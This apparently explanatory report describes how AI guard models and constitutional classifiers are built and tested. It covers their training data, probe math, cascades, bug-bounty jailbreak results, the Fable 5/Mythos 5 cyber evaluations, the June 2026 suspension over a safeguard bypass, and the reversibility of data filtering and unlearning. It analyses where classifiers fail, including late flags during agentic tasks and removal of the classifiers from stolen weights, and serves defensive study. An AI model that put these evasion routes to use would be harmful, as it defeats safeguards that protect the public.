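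**Guards trained from written rules.** *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) adapts the method behind Anthropic's constitutional classifiers to a guard with downloadable weights. Its developers wrote 46 policies, divided them into 2,940 subcategories, and used these to generate about 1.26 million training, validation and test prompts. For each harmful subcategory, they also generated harmless prompts with the same topic and vocabulary but a different intent. An invented example is the pair "How do I get into my ex's email?" and "How do I keep my ex out of my email?"

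The smaller version of HaloGuard 1.0, with 0.8 billion parameters, averaged an F1 of 90.9 across seven benchmarks. It missed 9.5% of harmful prompts and flagged 4.3% of harmless ones. The developers ran these tests themselves and attribute most of the apparent misses to labeling errors in the benchmarks. HaloGuard 1.0 classifies only prompts, and its developers left responses and streaming for later releases.

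### Harmless prompts that look dangerous

A guard's measured accuracy also depends on which harmless prompts the test includes. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) tested three guards on harmful prompts from three public collections and on two sets of harmless prompts. One set has 500 ordinary instructions from Alpaca. The other has 250 questions from XSTest that resemble harmful requests, such as how to "kill" a frozen computer program.

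For each combination, he set the threshold so that the guard flagged 1% of the harmless prompts, then measured recall:

| Guard | Harmful prompts from | Recall against Alpaca | Recall against XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma (9B) | AdvBench | 95% | 26% |
| | HarmBench | 85% | 31% |
| | JailbreakBench | 80% | 15% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | AdvBench | 99% | 93% |
| | HarmBench | 94% | 87% |
| | JailbreakBench | 96% | 88% |
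| WildGuard (7B) | AdvBench | 100% | 99% |
| | HarmBench | 100% | 99% |
| | JailbreakBench | 100% | 98% |

Both columns use the same harmful prompts with the same scores, and only the threshold differs. Ordinary instructions get low scores, so a low threshold keeps false positives at 1%. If a guard gives some harmless look-alikes high scores, the threshold has to be higher than nearly all of those scores, and harmful prompts that score below it get through.

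With only 250 look-alikes, 1% is two or three prompts, so a few unusual items can change these figures a lot. But a few unusual items don't fully explain ShieldGemma's problem. Llorente-Saguer also measured how often a randomly chosen harmful prompt scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. For ShieldGemma, this happened about 99% of the time when the harmless prompts came from Alpaca, but only 76% to 86% of the time when they came from XSTest.

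The training data probably explains much of the difference. Rao and colleagues trained WildGuard on data that included harmless prompts that look unsafe. They modelled these on XSTest's ten categories, such as words with two meanings, figurative language and historical events, so the training data contained the same kinds of prompt as the test. ShieldGemma's team used 10,500 training examples, drawn mainly from synthetic prompts about adversarial topics. Some were harmless, but training on harmless prompts about sensitive topics doesn't necessarily prepare a guard for words with two meanings, such as "kill" used for closing a program. Llorente-Saguer did not retrain either guard with different data, so his results can't confirm this explanation.

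WildGuard's near-perfect scores also come from an easy test using single, undisguised English prompts. Its F1 for prompts was only 77.8 on the broader mix of benchmarks that Liu and colleagues used. A deployer can learn more by running a guard on harmless messages from their own users. Messages to a recipe app may resemble the prompts in Alpaca, but messages to a hospital or a computer security company probably include many more harmless messages that look harmful.

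## How do constitutional classifiers work?

A constitutional classifier covers one domain in more detail than a guard model, which covers many kinds of harm. It learns its rules in training, whereas a developer can change a guard model's list of hazards at any time. Anthropic developed the method for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, where a harmless question and a dangerous one may differ only in a technical detail.

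Sharma and colleagues built the first version to stop universal jailbreaks. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, and a universal one works on the vast majority of forbidden questions in a domain. Making such a weapon takes many steps, and someone without training can't tell a correct instruction from a wrong one, so a single leaked answer is little help to them. A universal jailbreak is more dangerous because it effectively removes the chatbot's safeguards.

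### From written rules to training data

The constitution is a plain-language list of what is allowed and forbidden. The one for chemical weapons allows high-school chemistry, lists of common medications and the properties of household chemicals. It forbids help with acquiring restricted chemicals, purifying them or scaling up their production. Without the allowed categories, the classifier could learn to flag chemistry in general.

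Sharma and colleagues turned these rules into training examples in five steps:

1. A "helpful-only" model, which Anthropic had trained to be helpful but not to refuse, wrote questions for the categories.
2. The same model wrote harmful and harmless answers to them, and another model filtered out accidental refusals.
3. The team varied the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them, changing the system prompt or applying known jailbreak techniques.
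4. A model generated new jailbreak attempts from descriptions of known ones.
5. The team added harmless questions and answers from outside contractors.

They then fine-tuned language models on the results. To cover a new danger, the team edits the constitution, generates new examples and trains again. This takes longer than editing Llama Guard's list, but the classifier is trained on examples of every rule, whereas Llama Guard has only a line of text for a category that a developer adds. Larger classifiers, more training data and more kinds of variation all tended to improve performance.

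### Two separate classifiers

The first system had an input classifier that checked the prompt and an output classifier that checked the answer. The input classifier worked much like Llama Guard and output its classification as the next token after the prompt. The output classifier scored the answer at every token as it streamed.

Each score was a prediction about the whole answer, including the part that the main model had not yet written. Let *z*ₜ be the classifier's raw score at token *t*, and let σ be the sigmoid function, σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)), which turns any number into a probability. During training, the prediction at token *t* was

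*p*ₜ = (1 − *ω*) · σ(*z*ₜ) + *ω* · max(σ(*z*₁), …, σ(*z*ₜ))

The weight *ω* began at 0 and rose to 1 three quarters of the way through training. At first, only the current token's score counted, which kept training stable. Once *ω* reached 1, only the highest score so far counted. This matches how the system works in use, because the system can't undo a decision to stop an answer. If a harmless answer scores 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 at three tokens, the prediction at the third is 0.7, so training penalises the spike at every token that follows it.

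### What the first tests found

Sharma and colleagues tested a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They invited 405 people through HackerOne, a company that runs programmes paying people to find security flaws, and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on ten CBRN questions. About 183 of them actively took part, and the team estimated that they spent 4,720 hours in total (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417).

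The team scored each answer against a checklist of key facts produced by a helpful-only model. An answer succeeded if it earned at least half as many points as the helpful-only model's answers earned on average. None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions, though nine succeeded on more than six. When the team required as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no report succeeded on more than five questions, and the best tester succeeded on six across all their reports. Some of the higher scores probably overstate the harm, since long answers had more chances to earn points.

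Sharma and colleagues used the best tester's result to estimate how much the classifiers would hinder a long project. If a project has ten steps and each has an independent 60% chance of getting a detailed answer, the chance of getting all ten is about 0.6%. They offer this model as an illustration, but real steps are neither independent nor equally hard. Over 30 reports succeeded on the easiest question and only four on the hardest.

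The prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, which made it too strict to deploy. The team therefore built a second version that covered only chemical weapons, with smaller classifiers, recalibrated thresholds and a much longer list of allowed content. The success rate of jailbreak attempts that used techniques absent from the training data fell from 86% to under 5%, while refusals on Claude.ai rose by only 0.38 percentage points.

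However, the extensive human testing was on the first version, which was too strict to use. The practical second version had only automated testing, with jailbreak attempts prepared in advance that couldn't adapt to the classifier as a person can. Cunningham and colleagues later paid people to attack their own version of the two-classifier design, set to refuse few harmless requests, and the testers found four jailbreaks that worked on every target question. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a post about the later system, also mentions one universal jailbreak from a bug bounty on the first generation. This was presumably a different programme from the one in the original paper, which found none.

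### Reading both sides of the exchange

The first system was vulnerable because its input classifier checked only the user's question and its output classifier checked only the chatbot's answer. A harmful exchange could pass if each half looked harmless separately.

Cunningham and colleagues replaced the separate input and output classifiers with a single exchange classifier. They took the kind of input classifier they already had and gave it the answer as well as the prompt, and this worked without special training. The classifier scores new tokens in batches and reuses its computations from earlier ones, so it doesn't have to reread the conversation each time. It still needed about 50% more computing than the old pair, because a larger model now had to read every answer.

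A jailbreak can get past the classifiers and still produce a poor answer. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of expert-level science questions. The model normally answered 74.2% correctly, but only 49% with one jailbreak and 32.3% with another. The classifiers can therefore make an attack less useful even when they fail to stop it. But the gap between the two jailbreaks suggests that attackers could find others that weaken the model less.

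### A cheap check before an expensive one

To reduce computation, Cunningham and colleagues use two exchange classifiers in sequence. A small one checks every exchange and passes anything suspicious to a larger one, which makes the decision. The small classifier can therefore raise many false alarms without annoying users.

This arrangement, called a cascade, can catch only the harmful exchanges that the first stage flags and sends to the second. For example, if the first stage flags 97% of harmful exchanges and the second flags 95% of those, the cascade catches about 92%. The team therefore set the first stage's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of examples from its internal attacks.

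About a tenth of traffic reached the second stage. The first classifier was about a third of the size and cost of the second, but it processed all the traffic and so accounted for about 77% of the total cost. Any large further saving had to come from a cheaper first stage.

### How an activation probe works

An activation probe takes little extra compute because the main model has already done most of the computation. To generate its next token, a language model passes the text through a series of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. The model normally discards these activations after using them.

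The probe takes the activations at token *t* from every layer and joins them into one list, *ψ*ₜ. It multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and adds a constant:

*z*ₜ = *W* · *ψ*ₜ + *b*

*p*ₜ = σ(*z*ₜ)

Here *W* is the list of weights and *b* is the constant. A raw score *z*ₜ of 0 corresponds to a 50% probability of harm, a score of 2 to about 88%, and −3 to about 5%. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token for an open model with 27 billion parameters, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion.

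The probe doesn't change the main model. The software copies the main model's activations into the probe's formula and feeds nothing back into the layers. Training the probe adjusts *W* and *b* but leaves the main model's weights alone. The main model therefore computes the same activations and next-token probabilities with or without the probe. The probe's score can only lead the surrounding software to escalate or stop the exchange. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that future systems could feed classifier signals into the way the main model chooses its words, which would change what it writes.

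However, a company has to train a new probe for each main model, because each model's activations follow a different pattern. A developer who reaches a model only through an ordinary API can't add a probe, because the API returns text and not activations.

### Averaging over 16 tokens

A single word can produce a high score in a harmless answer. To stop such a spike from triggering a flag, Cunningham and colleagues averaged the raw scores over the latest 16 tokens during training:

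*a*ₜ = (*z*ₜ + *z*ₜ₋₁ + … + *z*ₜ₋₁₅) / 16

Suppose a history essay mentions a poison. Fifteen tokens each score −3, and the name of the poison, a single token, scores 6. That score alone would give a 99.8% probability of harm, but the average of all sixteen scores is about −2.4, which gives 8%. An answer that explains how to make the poison should produce high scores over many tokens in a row, which would raise the average.

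A window of about 16 tokens worked best in the tests. In live use, the system replaces the window with an exponential moving average, a running average in which older scores count for less and less, so it stores only one number instead of the last 16 scores.

### Why the loss is weighted

The probe has to give a score at every token, but each training example has only one label for the whole exchange. This causes a problem when two exchanges begin the same way. Both might open with a general explanation of how pesticides work before one turns to safe storage and the other to instructions for a weapon. If every token counted equally, training would push the score for the shared opening towards 50%, even though the opening is harmless in both cases.

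Cunningham and colleagues solved this by giving more weight to tokens with high scores. In training, the loss is the penalty for wrong predictions. Let *L*ₜ be the penalty at token *t*, which is −ln(σ(*a*ₜ)) if the exchange is harmful and −ln(1 − σ(*a*ₜ)) if it is harmless. The total loss is the sum of *w*ₜ · *L*ₜ over all tokens with a full window, where

*w*ₜ = e^(*a*ₜ/*τ*) / (the sum of e^(*a*/*τ*) over the same tokens)

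A small *τ* concentrates nearly all the weight on the highest scores, and a very large *τ* makes all the weights equal. The team used *τ* = 1.

For example, if an exchange had only four averaged scores (−3, −3, −3 and 4), the last would receive 99.7% of the weight.

| Label of the exchange | Loss with equal weights | Loss with the probe's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2.29 | 0.03 |
| Harmless | 1.04 | 4.01 |

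If the exchange is harmful, the probe's scores are right, because they are low at the opening and high when the harm appears. The weighted loss is close to zero, while equal weights would penalise the low scores at the start. If the exchange is harmless, the single high score is a serious mistake, since one flag is enough to block the rest of the answer. The weighted loss is then almost four times as large as the loss with equal weights.

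On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier human attacks, the averaging and the weighting each reduced the share of attacks that got through, and using both worked best. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded when the probe read all the layers, and more succeeded when it read fewer. The probe did better than the small classifier from the two-stage system and almost as well as the large one. But it flagged more harmless scientific requests, which is one reason to have a second classifier check what it flags.

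### Combining the probe with an external classifier

In the final system, the probe reads everything. If its score crosses a threshold, an external classifier, which is a separate language model that reads the text, scores the exchange too. The system then combines the two raw scores:

*z* = 0.55 · *z*(probe) + 0.45 · *z*(classifier)

Suppose a medical student asks how nerve agents affect the body. The probe gives a score of 2, and the external classifier gives −4 because the answer looks like an ordinary textbook explanation. The combined score is −0.7, which is below the threshold of 0, so the answer continues. If the classifier had given 3, the combined score would be 2.45 and the system would stop the answer. The scores and threshold here are invented.

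Combining two classifiers helps most when they make different mistakes. If each misses 10% of harmful exchanges and they always miss the same ones, the second adds nothing. If their mistakes are independent, only 1% of harmful exchanges get past both. When just one misses an exchange, the other may score it high enough to outweigh the miss.

Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe and the larger external classifier ranked jailbreak attempts less similarly than two external classifiers did. All three were trained on the same data, so the difference probably comes from their inputs. An external classifier has to infer the meaning of an exchange from the text. The probe reads the main model's internal processing of that text, which may already reflect what the user is really requesting, because the model needs that information to answer.

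Anthropic also argues that attackers will find it much harder to manipulate a model's internal activations than its final answer, but its post gives no measurements for this claim. In tests, a probe combined with the larger external classifier let fewer attacks through than either did alone, and fewer than a pair of external classifiers. The researchers chose the weights for each pair on the same data they used to compare the pairs, which could make the results look slightly better than they are, but equal weights did almost as well.

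### Results from human attackers

Cunningham and colleagues paid outside testers to attack four successive systems. Each tester had eight CBRN questions and looked for one strategy that would work on all of them. The researchers counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it succeeded on more than five of the eight questions, with answers that earned at least half as many points as an unguarded model's.

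| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Reported time to find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.01871 | 27 hours on average for the four that worked on all questions |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.00885 | 100 hours for the one that worked on all questions |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.00878 | 33 hours on average |
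| Probe with external classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.00505 | 30 hours |

The testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the last system, and none of them found a strategy that worked on all eight questions.

The clearest improvement came from reading both sides of the exchange. The three systems that do so had 8 vulnerabilities in about 993,000 attempts, less than half the rate of the older design. There is much weaker evidence that the last system is safer than the two-stage cascade. At the cascade's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, and if discoveries happen at random, there would be one or none in about half of test campaigns of that size.

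The systems also guarded different Claude models. For the last two campaigns, the researchers replaced half of the questions, gave testers sample questions with their checklists, and increased the rewards for universal jailbreaks. These changes should have made the testers more effective, so the later systems may have improved more than the table suggests.

A system that paid testers rarely break may still be vulnerable to others. No tester in the bounty programme found a jailbreak that got the model guarded by the two-stage cascade to answer every question in as much detail as an unguarded model. But Cunningham and colleagues note that outside experts, using automated tools and substantial effort, found universal jailbreaks for the cascade. They report no similar result for the final system. They thank the UK's AI Security Institute, its US counterpart and the research group FAR.AI for testing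 "various versions" but don't say which.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves, under cryptographic assumptions, that some language models could exist for which no efficient external filter can reliably detect harmful prompts.

### The design in use: Claude Fable 5

Anthropic adapted this design to guard against hacking when it released Claude Fable 5 to the public. The *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the version of the same model for selected partners, describes a probe that screens all traffic and an external classifier that helps judge suspicious exchanges. To train the cyber classifiers, Anthropic took a set of harmful exchanges, varied them to resemble the jailbreaks it worried about most, and added attacks from automated systems. It gave more weight to long tasks in which the model acts over many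 steps, because these could enable large-scale abuse.

On ExploitBench, which asks a model to exploit known flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser, the cyber classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after 27 turns on average. They have to follow such tasks as they develop, because the opening request alone would give them much less evidence.

Fable 5's classifiers also cover a wider range of requests than the original CBRN system. The cyber classifiers block work that could serve either attack or defence. In biology, Anthropic had previously blocked a narrow set of weapons-related questions. For Fable 5, it chose to send most biology and chemistry requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and said it hoped to narrow that range later. Other classifiers screen for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing model, and for work on building frontier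 language models.

Anthropic ran a public and a private bug bounty competition with the security company Gray Swan. In the public one, participants attacked Claude Opus 4.8 behind safeguards similar to Fable 5's, with the same external classifier but a different probe. By 5 June 2026, they had made about 100,000 attempts, or roughly 1,000 hours of work. They found two jailbreaks that worked on single, simpler tasks, but no universal jailbreak. The private competition used Fable 5 itself and received 2,000 submissions, none of which succeeded.

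In both competitions, participants had no API access, which ruled out highly automated attacks, and they couldn't rewind a conversation after a block. Anthropic tested the effect of rewinding with an automated attacker that had up to 400 turns per attempt and could rewind or start again. The attacker completed 5% of a set of short cyber tasks on Fable 5, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8 and 73% on Opus 4.7 with their usual safeguards. Anthropic describes some of these tasks as simple and useful for defence too, so it doesn't consider the 5% a sign of serious weakness.

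Outside experts made more progress than the participants in the bounty. In a few hours, the UK's AI Security Institute found a jailbreak that worked on single questions about hacking. After about two more days, it could sometimes get the model through several steps of a malicious task, but not reliably through a long one. These were interim results, and the institute was still testing when Fable 5 came out. Trajectory Labs, a company, got Opus 4.8 with Fable's safeguards to exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser. It had developed its method on an earlier version of the safeguards and needed five days to adapt it to the final one.

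Another tester reported that Fable 5 complied with none of its harmful single requests, even when the tester used 30 published jailbreaks. The institute's success on single questions shows that this result implies little about new jailbreaks. A developer can train a classifier on published techniques, but not on ones that haven't been invented yet.

These results are close to what Anthropic says it expects. It claims that the classifiers should withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts, but not that they are unbreakable. Its aim is to make jailbreaks slow and expensive enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them widely. Anthropic keeps all traffic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, partly to look for attacks spread over many separate requests.

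### OpenAI's two-tier biology monitor

OpenAI also uses a cascade. According to Cunningham and colleagues, a fast classifier first determines whether content is about biology, and a check that takes more compute runs only if it is. Anthropic's first stage instead looks for signs of a jailbreak or harmful content.

The question about why a bacterial culture stops growing is about biology, so OpenAI's first tier should send it to the second tier, which then has to judge whether the answer is dangerous. Anthropic's probe might not flag the exchange, and it would then get no second check. Recognising a topic is easier than recognising danger, so a topic filter should miss fewer dangerous exchanges. But it also has to send harmless biology questions, such as students' homework, to the second tier, which uses more compute.

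OpenAI introduced GPT-5 with both this monitor and a training method called safe-completions, which teaches the main model to give as much help as it safely can instead of either answering fully or refusing. OpenAI argued that this either-or choice suits biology and cybersecurity badly, because a general answer may be safe where a detailed one is not. A classifier that can only pass or block an answer has the same limitation, but it can catch answers in which the main model gives too much detail. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes that model's safeguards as similar overall to those of earlier models in the series, which suggests that OpenAI kept both the monitor and safe-completions.

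### The three kinds compared

Some systems combine features of more than one kind. HaloGuard, for example, is a guard model whose developers trained it from written policies. In their usual forms, the three kinds differ as follows:

| | Moderation endpoint | Guard model | Constitutional classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | A provider such as OpenAI hosts it, and the app's developer calls it | The app's developer, or a hosting company | The company that runs the main model |
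| What it reads | Text or images that the developer submits | A prompt, or a prompt with its answer, usually together with a list of hazards | The prompt and the answer as it grows; a probe reads the main model's activations |
| Whose rules it applies | The provider's categories, with the developer's thresholds | A default list, which the developer can often edit | The company's own rules, which the classifier learns in training |
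| How broad it is | Many general harms, such as hate, violence and self-harm | Many general harms, and sometimes categories that the developer adds | One high-risk domain at a time, such as CBRN weapons or hacking |
| What a flag does | Nothing until the developer's code acts on it | Nothing until the developer's code acts on it | Stops the answer, and the user gets a refusal or an answer from another model |

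## What capabilities and knowledge stay in the model behind the classifiers?

None of the three kinds of classifier changes the main model's weights, so the model keeps whatever it knew or could do before. A classifier changes what the user receives only when it flags an input, and anyone who runs the model without the classifier still gets the model's own answer to that input.

The claim holds for each answer the model writes, not for each prompt. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce one answer that an output check passes and another that it blocks. The claim also assumes that the system prompt, tools and settings are the same in both cases, which they aren't if Anthropic responds to a flag by adding instructions.

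The argument doesn't reveal how much ability the classifier withholds. To find out, someone has to test the model with the classifiers off.

### Two products from one set of weights

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026, allow a comparison of the same model with and without some of its classifiers. They have the same weights and, according to Anthropic's launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), differ in their safeguards. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and gave a small group of partners Mythos 5, which has the cyber classifiers lifted.

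Anthropic says Fable 5 performs effectively the same as Mythos 5 in sessions without a fallback. This fits the argument but supports it only weakly, because Anthropic may have inferred it from the shared weights. Anthropic also reports benchmark results that fit the argument, with Fable 5 scoring about as well as Mythos 5 where the classifiers don't trigger, and about as well as the older Claude Opus 4.8, its fallback model at launch, where they do.

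*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, August 2026) describes how the company rewrote the constitution for its broad biology classifier and retrained the classifier. Biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% in Anthropic's tests, and Fable 5 began to answer questions about lab results and symptoms that had previously triggered fallbacks. The post describes no change to the main model. If the model did not change, it has been able to answer these questions since June.

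### What the model can do with the safeguards off

Anthropic ran its cyber tests on Mythos 5 with all safeguards off. In the Firefox test, the model received crashes that an earlier Claude model had found in version 147 of the browser. It had to turn one into a working exploit, a program that uses a flaw to make the browser do something it shouldn't, in this case read a secret and copy it elsewhere. Mythos 5 succeeded in 221 of 250 trials.

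ExploitBench, the Chrome test, uses 41 known flaws and divides the path to a full exploit into 16 steps, or "flags", ranging from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker chooses. In uninterrupted runs, Mythos 5 captured an average of 10.44 flags and ran arbitrary code on more than half of the 41 flaws. When the test software prompted it to keep trying after it stopped early, the average rose to 10.75, the figure Anthropic uses to compare models.

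| Test | Measure | Mythos 5 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox 147 | Trials that ended in a full exploit | 88.4% | 70.8% | 8.8% |
| ExploitBench | Average flags captured, out of 16 | 10.75 | 9.90 | 5.56 |
| OSS-Fuzz | Programs in which the model could at least write to memory it shouldn't | 32.4% | 31.1% | 18.2% |
| OSS-Fuzz | Programs that the model could at least crash | 80.0% | 76.7% | 61.5% |
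| CyberGym | Known flaws reproduced on the first try | 83.8% | 83.1% | 78.1% |

Mythos 5 is only slightly better than Opus 4.8 at reproducing a known flaw, but about ten times as likely to build a full exploit in the Firefox test. Opus 4.8 often makes partial progress but rarely finishes. The classifiers therefore mainly withhold the ability to complete an exploit, because a Fable 5 user could still get help with the earlier stages from Opus 4.8, the fallback model, subject to its own safeguards.

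These scores don't translate directly into attacks on real browsers. The Firefox test uses the browser's code engine without the sandbox that normally contains it, and ExploitBench gives the model the patch that fixes each flaw.

The UK's AI Security Institute independently tested early versions of Mythos 5 and found the model about as capable as Mythos Preview. It completed a simulated attack on a company network in 6 of 10 attempts but failed to complete one on an industrial control system. Neither simulation included active defenders. The institute judged the model capable of attacking small, weakly secured company networks once it has a way in.

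The biology tests also measured the model's knowledge without the classifiers, mostly using an earlier helpful-only version. Two biology experts rated it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist or better. Reviewers praised its command of the literature, while the chemistry testers found arithmetic errors and invented quantities that it presented as confidently as real ones. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards, but judged that the model did not reach the company's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

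### Twenty-seven turns before the flag

Fable 5's cyber classifiers took an average of 27 turns to flag an ExploitBench episode and left 3 of the 410 episodes unflagged. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) defines a turn as one round of thinking and one tool call, such as running a command or writing a file. An episode can last up to 300 turns, so the average flag came at 9% of the limit.

Those early turns may not have helped an attacker much. The model has the patch, so it can find the faulty code mostly by reading, and Lee and Brumley treat this step as a minimum. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) found that every model they compared could reach or trigger the flaws, but only the more recent ones could go further. If Mythos 5 spends its first turns reaching or triggering the flaws, a flag at turn 27 stops it before it does much that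 a weaker model couldn't.

However, Anthropic doesn't report how many flags the model had captured when the classifiers intervened, and in some episodes they could have intervened much later than average. The classifiers may not have stopped anything in this test. Five trials on each of 41 flaws in two conditions make 410 episodes, the same number of runs that Mythos 5 completed without safeguards, so Anthropic may have scored those runs with the classifiers afterwards.

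Anthropic makes a stronger claim in the launch post, that the classifiers "prevent Fable from making any progress" on exploitation and hacking tasks. The supporting graph covers four tests (Firefox, OSS-Fuzz, CyberGym and CyScenarioBench) but not ExploitBench. For this graph, Anthropic set Fable 5 to block flagged requests instead of handing them to Opus 4.8, and nobody tried to evade the safeguards.

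The scoring also affects what counts as progress. The Firefox score in the graph counts only full exploits, so a model that did half the work before a block would score zero. OSS-Fuzz gives partial credit even for a crash, so a zero there is better evidence that the classifiers intervened early. ExploitBench would be a harder test of that claim because it gives credit for merely reaching the faulty code, which a model could easily do in 27 turns.

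The delay matters more for an agent, a model that carries out a task through a series of tool calls, than for a chatbot that only writes text. An output check can withhold text before anyone reads it, but a flag can't undo a command the agent has already run. Suppose someone tells an agent to "check" another company's server. By turn 15 the agent has found an old password in a file and copied the customer list. A flag at turn 16 prevents the next step, but the user already has the list.

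Even when the early turns do no damage, they can produce useful notes that the user could give to another model. The fallback model presumably sees the earlier conversation too, so it might build on Fable 5's findings and get further than it would alone. Anthropic concludes that Fable 5 performs almost identically to Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks, but its system card gives no separate Fable 5 scores to check this against.

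In the three unflagged episodes, the model may have given up early and produced nothing worth flagging, or it may have built an exploit that the classifiers missed. Anthropic doesn't say which. Three in 410 is 0.7%, and if the episodes were independent, the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.2% to 2%. At 0.7%, someone who ran 1,000 such attempts could expect about seven to pass unflagged, but the other 993 would give Anthropic ample reason to investigate the account.

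### Why developers test without classifiers

If Fable 5 scores zero on an exploit task, it could mean that the model lacks the ability or that a classifier blocked its responses. The difference matters for safety because a better jailbreak could release an ability that a classifier was blocking.

Anthropic gives two reasons for reporting its cyber results with safeguards off: the underlying capability is most relevant to its risk assessment, and partners who use Mythos 5 for security work have access to that capability. A third reason comes from its biology assessment. Anthropic thinks a determined and highly sophisticated state attacker could have a significant chance of reaching the model's biological capabilities without safeguards, for instance by stealing the weights, though it doesn't think such attackers are making this a priority. A thief wouldn't have to copy the classifiers, so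 the results for Mythos 5 would apply to the stolen model.

Switching off the classifiers isn't always enough to measure what a model can do, because the model may still refuse. This is why Anthropic used the helpful-only version for much of its biology testing. Even that version sometimes refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the tasks, though Anthropic doesn't think this changed its conclusions much.

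To measure the safeguards, Anthropic designed hacking tasks that the older models Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 could usually complete, then had testers try to get Fable 5 to do them. Since the tasks were within Fable 5's ability, a failure would most likely be due to a refusal or a block.

### The suspension of June 2026

On 12 June, three days after the release, the US government restricted access to both models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), an export control directive citing national security authorities barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company says it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

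According to Anthropic, the letter contained no specific details of the concern. The company understood that the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. It disagreed that a narrow bypass justified withdrawing the model, and argued that applying the same standard to every company would essentially halt new releases. It also said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

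Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) attributes the directive to a report by Amazon researchers. Anthropic tested other models and found that several less capable ones could produce the results in the report, so it concluded that the bypass had not exposed any ability unique to Mythos-class models. It trained a new classifier anyway, which blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding.

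The government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 became available again worldwide the next day. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, confirmed the change. Most of the other details come from Anthropic, which had an interest in presenting the bypass as minor.

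Anthropic described a new classifier and closer cooperation with the government, but mentioned no change to the weights. By that account, the model that returned in July had all the capabilities of the one withdrawn in June. The new classifier made one way of reaching those capabilities much less reliable.

### Changing what the model knows

Two other methods aim to change the model itself. Data filtering removes material on a dangerous subject before the main training, so that the model never learns it. Unlearning fine-tunes a finished model to lose what it has learned about the subject.

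*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) tested data filtering on models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. These models train by predicting hidden building blocks of a protein. The team trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, some on all the data and others on data without viral proteins, then compared how well the models handled viral and other proteins.

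In one test, the models ranked mutations by their effect on a protein, and the score showed how well the ranking matched laboratory measurements, from 0 for no relationship to 1 for a perfect match. Growing the model from 8 million to 3 billion parameters improved the score on viral proteins by 0.196 with the full data, but by only 0.071 with the filtered data. On other proteins the gains were almost identical, 0.232 and 0.231. Filtering therefore limited the ability it targeted, more so in larger models, and barely changed performance on other proteins.

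The measured effect of filtering varied widely between virus families. At 3 billion parameters, filtering lowered the score on viral proteins by 0.124 on average, but by 0.342 for retroviruses, the only family for which Maiwald and colleagues could be confident of any loss. The loss was only 0.018 for the family that includes influenza, so a developer who filtered out viruses to make a model safer would have achieved very little for influenza on this measure.

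The team then tried to reverse the filtering by fine-tuning the models on the missing proteins, which restored nearly all of the lost performance. The most expensive case, predicting hidden parts of viral proteins with the largest model, took between 12 and 20 hours on one H100, a graphics processor for AI work, and cost $47 to $79. The cost rose with the size of the model, but even the largest had only 3 billion parameters. Anyone attempting this also needs the missing data, which may be harder to obtain than the computing time.

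An experiment with language models, which are much closer to chatbots than protein models are, points in the same direction. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) filtered text related to dual-use biology out of the training data. Maiwald and colleagues report that a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on the filtered data needed up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, on 305 million tokens, to recover the missing knowledge. They estimate that a run would cost about $50, assuming the attacker already has a suitable dataset.

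Unlearning seems easier to reverse. Maiwald and colleagues cite three studies from 2024 and 2025 as evidence that jailbreaks or a few hundred steps of fine-tuning can restore, with negligible effort, what unlearning or refusal training had suppressed. This quick recovery suggests that much of the knowledge was still in the weights. *Deep Ignorance* likewise concludes that methods applied after the main training usually fail to remove unwanted knowledge thoroughly.

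For someone who holds a copy of the weights, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | What it changes | What it takes to get the ability back |
|---|---|---|
| Safety classifier | The software around the model | Running the model without the classifier |
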